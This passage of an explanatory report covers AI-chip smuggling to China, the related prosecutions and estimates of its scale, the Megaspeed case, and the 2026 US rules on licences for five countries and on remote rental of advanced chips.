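Prosecutors also allege that the group deceived two sets of inspectors. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers when they audited the buyer in August 2025, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real machines had already gone to China. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a camera recorded Sun and others moving serial-number labels on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say Sun then posed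 as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. Liaw denies the charges. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court postponed Liaw's trial, originally set for November 2026, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The company is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator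 pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* notes that news reports have named Alibaba as the final recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies.

A week before Sun's plea, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

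| Defendant | Case | Plea | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Operation Gatekeeper | Guilty, October 10, 2025 | Convicted; Hsu's sentencing set for February 18, 2026 |
| Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Operation Gatekeeper | Not guilty | Awaiting trial as of March 2026 |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Super Micro servers | Guilty, October 8, 2026 | Sentencing set for September 8, 2027 |
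| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro servers | Not guilty | Due in court on May 3, 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Super Micro servers | None | At large in Taiwan |
| Greg Lui | Earthmade Computer | None reported | Arrested October 1, 2026 |

Most of the money in these cases is therefore tied to allegations that no jury has heard. Sun's plea supports the claim that the Super Micro scheme existed but doesn't establish what Liaw knew. Prosecutors have also had setbacks. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five federal cases and notes that a judge excluded key evidence in one of them.

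### Payments, insiders and delay

In several cases the payments didn't match the declared sale. Chinese money financed Hsu's purchases. Lui allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*, though shipping companies have little use for AI servers. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles filed a complaint against two people behind ALX Solutions, which had sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* says that the companies to which ALX was supposedly exporting hadn't paid it. A seller is more likely to notice such a scheme if it checks who is paying as well as who is buying.

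Know-your-customer checks help less when the seller's own staff are involved. They work only if the seller wants to know the truth about a buyer, and a salesperson who has landed a large order has reason not to. The Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared false records so that the company's compliance team would approve the orders. Super Micro's shareholders have sued the company and accused it of concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

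American cases have also tended to come long after the shipments. Lui was arrested about two years after most of the sales that prosecutors attribute to him. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* alleges that three people charged in March 2026 began ordering servers in the names of Thai companies in May 2023. Operation Gatekeeper was quicker, because agents intercepted goods while the scheme was still running. Even when a smuggler is convicted, the servers stay in China unless agents seized them on the way. Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition" after Lui's arrest, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. That may be true for the people who go to prison, but it is less clearly true for customers who have had working servers since 2024.

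### How many chips?

The best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024 comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who published it in 2025 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Because nobody counts smuggled chips directly, they worked from public reports of smuggling and allowed for deals that no reporter or investigator had found.

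An allowance for undetected smuggling can by itself produce a very wide range of estimates. If known cases add up to 15,000 chips and represent half of all smuggling, the true total is 30,000. If they represent a twentieth, it is 300,000. Investigators can't tell from the known cases which share is right, because the smugglers they catch may differ from those they miss.

Court records allow a rough check on the lower end. In one of Lui's alleged purchases, 27 servers with H100s cost about $7.6 million. If each held eight chips, as such servers usually do, the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price,

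- the $50 million worth that reached China in Hsu's case would be about 1,400 chips
- Lui's alleged $300 million would be about 8,600
- the $510 million in the Super Micro indictment would be about 14,600
- the full $2.5 billion of Super Micro orders would be about 71,000.

Newer chips cost more, so the true numbers in the Super Micro case are probably lower. Lui's alleged sales were spread over 2023 and 2024, and prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began in late 2023. If both sets of allegations are right, a total of 10,000 for 2024 would leave few chips for other smugglers, so it is probably too low.

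The middle estimate is commercially plausible. At $35,000 each, 140,000 chips would have cost $4.9 billion, about 4 per cent of the roughly $115 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. A trade of that size, or even twice that size, could go unnoticed in the company's accounts, so sales data do little to rule out the upper end of the range.

Estimates also vary because analysts count different things. An estimate may count chips that a smuggler ordered, chips that left the United States or chips that arrived in China, and in Hsu's case the first figure is about three times the last. Chips also differ in power, so a count that mixes old and new models is a poor measure of how much compute China gained. Some chips that Chinese companies use stay in Southeast Asian data centres, where renting them was generally legal until late 2026. An analyst's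 total can change by more than 100,000 chips depending on whether they treat a large importer there as renting out chips or smuggling them.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, looked for individual transactions instead. It searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. The institutions had bought them through uncredentialed companies as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, in Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025. These had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. The average shipment was worth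 $268,000, a little less than one of Lui's eight-chip servers.

Together the two sets of transactions come to about $15 million, or 3 per cent of what prosecutors say the Super Micro group diverted in about three weeks. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. Its search would miss servers that smugglers labelled as generic computer parts. The method is therefore of little use for measuring the trade, but its findings show that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese institutions in early 2026, some of them through countries that rarely appear in the American prosecutions.

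### Megaspeed

C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg and The New York Times have described it as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. At $35,000 per chip, that would be about 130,000 chips, close to CNAS's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024. But much of the hardware went into data centres whose capacity Megaspeed rented to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Investigators have been trying to find out whether some of it went on to China. C4ADS concluded only that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

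US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that they looked into whether false declarations were made when the company and its founder, Alice Huang, bought servers, and that Singapore has since barred Huang from returning. In May the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June officials carried out an on-site check of hardware the company had already received, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. According to Raj's *Explained*, Huang left the company in August 2025.

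For the next 15 months the US government took no public action against the company. In November 2026 the case became a political scandal. US officials told newspapers that they suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, a claim that no court has tested. Reports also linked her personally to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, on November 23.

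On the day of his return, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a unit of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company.

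The listing came 21 months after Singapore opened its inquiry and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it can't have cut off many direct sales. Former US official Chris McGuire argued that it would have almost no effect. His reason was that BIS had not attached "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign-made goods based on American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, because a separate rule already puts advanced AI chips under US control wherever they are made. That reading fits the regulations better, and under it the omission mainly leaves Megaspeed able to obtain less powerful foreign-made products.

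The scandal did affect who made policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, while the Commerce Department, which controls it, had not acted. When BIS issued new chip rules on November 16, days after Huang's resignation, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written them. This sequence suggests that embarrassment overcame resistance within the government. The content of the rules may not have come from the scandal, because officials had been discussing diversion through Southeast Asia since at least the previous year.

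On November 27, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips had been installed at a data centre in China linked to Alice Huang, and traced one server rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*).

### Enforcement in Asia and at BIS

American agents can't search a warehouse in Malaysia without local consent, so the United States has pressed governments along the route to act themselves. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) reports that companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. It gives Malaysian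 officials grounds to stop a shipment even if they can't prove a breach of American law. Permit rules are least effective against people who misdescribe their cargo.

Taiwan went further on August 24, 2026, when prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include two Super Micro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia, whom prosecutors called the "central figure". It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal chip exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The group allegedly used false documents to claim that the servers were for a Taiwanese data centre, and 74 of them reached China, according to PCWPlus' *Nvidia-alkalmazottat is megvádoltak egy Kínába csempészett AI-szerverekkel kapcsolatos ügyben*. Taiwanese authorities can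 also arrest people whom American courts can't reach, such as Chang, the fugitive in the Super Micro case, who lives in Taiwan but remains at large.

BIS is small for the task. Its fiscal 2025 budget of about $191 million paid for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The extra $215 million BIS has requested for 2027 is less than half the value of the servers the Super Micro group allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

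More officers would allow more frequent inspections, but an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can't tell the replica servers from real ones. Switching the machines on reveals more, but it takes longer and requires technical training. Some members of Congress and researchers would rather have the chips report their own location.

### Licences for five countries

BIS responded to the wider pattern on November 16, 2026 with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. The rule limits the computing power that foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of them. BIS wrote that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim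 Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide licence requirement BIS had never enforced. The new requirement is narrower than the one it replaces, but it imposes a real restriction on exporters to the five countries, who had faced none in practice.

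The main change for smuggling is that officials can now examine a sale before the chips leave. Previously, an exporter could ship to a Malaysian customer based on the customer's declaration, and officials might examine the sale years later, if at all. They still depend largely on what the applicant tells them, and a false end user can appear on a licence application as easily as on a purchase order. But officials can more easily spot a newly formed company with no data centre when they have to read the file, and a false application gives prosecutors further evidence.

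BIS will review applications case by case. It will consider how well the destination country enforces export controls and how closely it works with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A government that wants its companies to receive chips thus has a reason to police diversion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS also warned it would monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to serve the seven newly listed companies, and its trade minister had already announced that the data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use.

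Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, don't need the licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments. This exempts the large American cloud providers, which have compliance departments and a lot to lose. But an American headquarters is weak evidence that a company is honest. Hsu ran Hao Global from a vacant office suite in Texas, and prosecutors in Tampa allege that a company registered as an estate agent, which had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. The reports give investigators a record to check, but only after the chips have shipped.

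Smugglers can also move to other countries. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, of which only Malaysia is on the new list. The servers in the Keelung case were supposedly for a data centre in Taiwan, which isn't on the list either. Setting up a new route takes time and money, so the rule may reduce smuggling for a while even if the trade moves. But in the break-even model, scarcer chips bring a higher markup, which would help pay for the new route.

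### The cost to lawful buyers

The licence requirement applies to every non-American buyer in the five countries, although few are likely to be smuggling. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that he expected "delays of months" for new projects with Chinese links. Lenders won't commit to a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive, he said, and some Malaysian deals were on hold even before the rule. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Shares in Malaysian data-centre companies fell by more than a tenth the day after the announcement, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, an article on a German investors' website.

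Hendrichs also expected difficulties for telecoms companies, research institutes and government projects that want to own their chips. Firms that rent from American cloud providers are less affected, so the rule gives those providers an advantage over local competitors, whether or not it reduces smuggling. The rule may also be temporary. Trump was on his way to meet President Xi Jinping when BIS announced it, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading company eToro, suggested that the controls could serve as a "fresh bargaining chip", much as the H20 restriction had in 2025.

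Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, replied that the figures exaggerate his country's part in the trade. According to 2025 statistics, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Wong said the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because sellers ship them directly to their final destinations. His government tracks those that do arrive and offered to help US officials check them, though it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls as such.

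The distinction matters for estimates of smuggling because a company's billing address identifies who pays for a chip but not where the chip is. Treating the gap between 22 and 1 per cent as contraband would include a large amount of ordinary trade. But Wong's figures don't show where the remaining chips went. A company such as Megaspeed can buy chips from Singapore and install them in another country, where Singapore can't track them.

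## Renting restricted chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without owning them by renting time on them in a Malaysian or Japanese data centre. It sends its data and code over the internet and downloads the trained model. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, and nobody has to falsify a document. Until November 2026 such rentals appeared to be legal, which made them avoidance rather than evasion. BIS now restricts the largest rentals and claims that some had been illegal since 2023.

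### Why the shipping rules left rental out

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits, and rented computing power is none of these. BIS took this view in its earlier advice on cloud computing, reasoning that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An exporter therefore needed a licence to send an advanced chip to a Chinese company, but not to send one to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese tenants.

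The October 2023 rule made the position less clear. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Lawyers at the time thought BIS was aiming at purchases through foreign subsidiaries and branches (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy H100s without a licence. But if a Singaporean company bought the chips, kept them and rented them to a Chinese tenant, the rule left unclear whether they were "for" the tenant. In the same notice, BIS asked for public comments on rented computing and wrote that it was still considering a response, which suggests its officials didn't think the rule banned the practice.

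In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Officials would have learned who was renting chips, but the rule wouldn't have stopped Chinese companies from renting them, and it wouldn't have covered an independent data centre in Malaysia. The Biden administration left office without finalising it.

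### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with rental mainly by limiting where large numbers of chips could go. Close allies could buy them with few restrictions, while countries under an arms embargo could expect to be refused. Most other countries faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. Within these limits, a single customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and larger data-centre operators could apply for preapproved status. A separate control on the parameters of the most advanced models would have covered some models that Chinese companies trained on rented chips.

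BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had only restated older BIS guidance. For the next 18 months, the main official advice on foreign data centres was that exporters should look more closely at those above 10 megawatts.

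Congress considered changing the law instead. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to computing power that foreign adversaries reach through the cloud. He argued that "physical export controls" didn't apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, and BIS supported it. The Senate had not passed it by November, when BIS issued its own rule. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

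### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, according to the law firm Sheppard in the National Law Review (2026). Sheppard attributes much of this rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. It also asks why anyone would have smuggled chips into China when they could apparently rent them out legally from a neighbouring country. In the break-even model, legal rental holds down the markup on smuggled chips, so a ban on rental should make smuggling more profitable.

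The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented foreign capacity would provide about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. That share depends on how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad and how much they have at home, and neither figure is public. If they rented 100 units abroad and had 300 in China, the share would be 25 per cent. If smugglers had brought in another 60 units that the analyst missed, the true share would be 22 per cent. If half of the rented capacity attributed to Chinese tenants served other customers instead, it would be 14 per cent. Errors about who the tenants are can therefore matter more than errors about smuggling, and data centres rarely disclose their tenants. The share would also fall if China admitted the H200s that BIS has licensed.

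### The limit of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule that introduced the licence requirement for five countries also restricts rental, by placing conditions on the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved) to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The control applies worldwide, including to data centres that American companies run abroad. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

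BIS did not translate the limit into numbers of chips, but Sheppard did. Its figures imply the following maximums.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 |

(Nvidia's rounded speed of 989 trillion operations per second gives the H100 a TPP of 15,824, slightly below Sheppard's figure.)

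The limit is low by commercial standards, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, 757 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the size at which the 2025 guidance recommended closer scrutiny. But a company could still train a large model within the limit. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s would do that work in about five months.

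Suppose a provider in Japan, which isn't one of the five countries, has 5,000 H100s and rents 757 of them to a company based in Shanghai. Their aggregate TPP is 757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824, so the provider needs no licence. One more chip would bring the total to 12,000,656, which exceeds the limit. Although that chip wouldn't move, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. The provider would therefore need a licence, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so in practice the provider can rent out up to 94 servers without exceeding the limit.

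The additional server could also affect the provider's other business. As worded, the rule covers any chips going to a data centre that exceeds the limit, whoever will use them. If the provider ordered 1,000 more chips for Japanese customers, the supplier would need a licence for the whole order. A provider with many other customers therefore has a reason to stay well below the limit.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear whether the rule requires a provider to add separate customers together. If the provider rents 400 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million.

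Dividing one customer's chips between two buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers". BIS defines these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Two linked sites that each provide 379 H100s to a restricted customer count as one site providing 758, which is slightly over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they offer restricted customers from the rest.

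BIS applies the limit to each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to each Chinese company. A company could therefore rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the limit. This would be enough to run finished models or train small ones. Training one large model on all the chips is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results, and connecting the data centres for this could make them count as a linked group.

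The limit is also the same however long the chips are rented. A customer can rent 757 H100s for a year, getting 9,084 chip-months of work, without a licence requirement. Renting 5,000 for one month provides only 5,000 chip-months but is more than six times the limit. This makes large, short training runs harder to arrange than long, steady use, even when the steady use adds up to more computing.

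The new control doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Sheppard points out that the rule's text doesn't restrict what a Chinese company rents from an American site. The American companies that run these sites may still refuse Chinese customers for other reasons.

### Indirect customers and unanswered questions

Chinese companies could try to avoid a limit on direct rental by having someone else rent for them. BIS therefore counts computing power that a data centre provides to a company outside the restricted countries if that company trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. The last condition is very broad. If a developer in Singapore builds a model for its own reasons and later sells a Chinese retailer access to it, the developer's rented chips may count towards the limit under BIS's wording,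 even though the retailer never influenced the training.

Exporters must also obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. BIS says this should stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The check is broader than the test for which companies count towards the limit. For example, the data centre would have to check for a minority Chinese shareholder, but that shareholder wouldn't necessarily make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching the idea of an ultimate parent, though, to include control without majority ownership.

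If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS already used a similar presumption for foundries. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so deliberate ignorance was never a complete defence. But BIS would previously have needed evidence of what the exporter knew, and a data centre's refusal to answer can now provide it.

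Exporters that ship without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS approval, as K&L Gates explains in a separate National Law Review (2026) article. This makes it harder for a data centre to claim it didn't know the rule. A foreign server maker also can't avoid the control by building American chips into its own machines, because BIS has removed the usual de minimis exemption when someone in the chain knows of a prohibited use.

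### The February deadline and recommender systems

The rule does not permanently exempt existing contracts. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days if it wants to continue, or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is February 17, 2027, and notes that applying by then isn't enough. A provider could therefore have to stop its service because officials haven't decided on its application in time.

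BIS didn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. It is unclear whether the term includes smaller amounts.

The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A system that generates text, images, video or software doesn't qualify. BIS apparently considers recommender systems less dangerous than training language models, but the same chips can be used for both. To use the exemption, the exporter must report the customer, the computing power and the checks it made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The report is based on what the customer said it would run, so it can't be used to verify what the customer later runs.

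Katten also found that the text of the rule appears to contradict the explanation BIS published with it. The text exempts recommender systems, but the explanation says that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and can resolve the contradiction when it revises the rule. Until it does, a provider that relies on the exemption risks having misunderstood it.

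### Does BIS have the power to control rental?

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. WilmerHale question whether the Act authorises a rule that also restricts a service provided by foreign companies. They note that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover such services, and had backed a bill that Congress described as expanding BIS's powers.

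The objection is weakest against the conditions on exporters. BIS has long based licence requirements on how the buyer will use the goods, as in its 2022 restriction on supplies to Chinese supercomputers. The Act also supports the provision on later changes of use, since it defines a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or end user of an item there.

The order to existing data centres is harder to justify. An operator that received its chips legally and has kept the same customers hasn't exported anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale observe that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the operator's new licence would lift. But BIS may not need to settle the question in court, because it can restrict future chip supplies to an operator that ignores the deadline, and few data centres could remain competitive without new American chips.

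BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests, but doesn't prove, that it lacks the power to regulate remote access under current law. An agency that believes it has a power may still ask Congress for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS rules from most of the ordinary procedures for judicial review, so a court is most likely to decide the question in a case where BIS tries to punish a company and the company argues that the rule was invalid.

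### Were some rentals already illegal?

BIS also used the rule to reinterpret the words "for an entity" in its October 2023 rule, which it now says were never limited to companies that received the chips. On this reading, an exporter already needed a licence if a restricted company had bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its total computing power. BIS urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

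The older requirement depends on a customer's share of the data centre, while the new limit is an absolute amount, so a rental can break one without breaking the other. If a Chinese company uses 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, that is only 9.5 million TPP but 60 per cent of the total, so by BIS's account the exporter needed a licence even before November 2026. If the company uses 2,000 of 10,000 H100s, its share is only 20 per cent, but it is using nearly 32 million TPP and exceeds only the new limit. The 757 chips in the Japanese example satisfy both rules because they are only 15 per cent of the provider's total.

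Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable", and most of the evidence supports the law firm's view. The 2023 rule didn't mention a 50 per cent test, and BIS had publicly treated rented computing as an open question. Lawler's bill would also have been less necessary if the largest rentals were already illegal. BIS has a better argument about data centres built and equipped for a single Chinese tenant, because those chips can naturally be described as exported "for" the tenant, whoever owned them on paper. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider whose Chinese customers happened to grow from 45 to 55 per cent of its business.

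The claim could still influence companies that think it is wrong. A company that reports itself may receive a smaller penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that might have been legal. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before reporting. If the company stays silent, BIS may still learn of the arrangement from the company's application for the February deadline.

### What can a provider verify?

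A data centre operator can look up its direct customer's registered owners, see who pays the bills and measure how many chips the customer uses, but it usually can't see what the customer is computing or for whom. A customer that trains a model for a client has commercial reasons to keep the client's name private, and an operator that insisted on reading customers' data and contracts would lose business to one that didn't.

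A server maker may export servers to a data centre, which rents them to a software company, which uses them to train a model for a client in China. The server maker deals only with the data centre, so what it learns about the client depends on answers from the data centre and the software company. It can check that those answers are complete and consistent, but often not whether they are true.

Katten advises providers to ask customers what they will use the chips for, to prohibit resale and use by restricted companies, and to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. It treats a large dedicated cluster or an opaque reseller as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that providers may have to renegotiate existing contracts, which often don't entitle them to information about a customer's own customers. Such clauses allow a provider to act on suspicion and give it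 a record to show BIS, but they don't expose a customer who lies carefully.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already made checks on remote users a condition of licences for chips like the H200. Buyers had asked for those licences, and BIS could refuse them. The November rule depends more on private companies to identify which transactions need a licence. The presumption of knowledge gives these companies a reason to question customers, but also to reject any whose answers would take too long to check. Legitimate companies with Chinese investors or clients may therefore find it harder to rent chips, even when the rule allows it.

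A provider that discovers it is renting chips to a forbidden customer can end access the same day, whereas nobody can recover a server that has reached China. This advantage over sales is an argument for licensing some rentals instead of pushing Chinese demand towards smugglers. But ending access doesn't undo the work already done, and a customer that has downloaded its trained model can use it without the provider.

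### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and Southeast Asia

BIS (2026) credited other parts of the government with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual credit makes the government's internal disagreement public, and companies may reasonably wonder how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that others wrote. Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. John Moolenaar of the House committee on China welcomed the rule.

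China's government objected on November 17. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule a case of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Part of his complaint was that Washington was interfering in trade between China and other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the threat came days before Trump's meeting with Xi.

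Malaysia and Singapore, whose data centres could lose Chinese tenants, have offered information rather than threatening to retaliate. Malaysia's planned disclosures and the checks Singapore has offered would help officials locate chips but not show who is renting them.

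## Evasion in chipmaking and China's own chip supply

Chinese companies can also design their own AI processors and pay a foreign foundry to make them. Huawei used TSMC this way until September 2020, when new American rules stopped foundries that use American equipment from making Huawei's chips without a licence. Four years later, chips made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's AI processors.

### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

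In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC told the US Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo was linked to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, and said it had never done business with Huawei.

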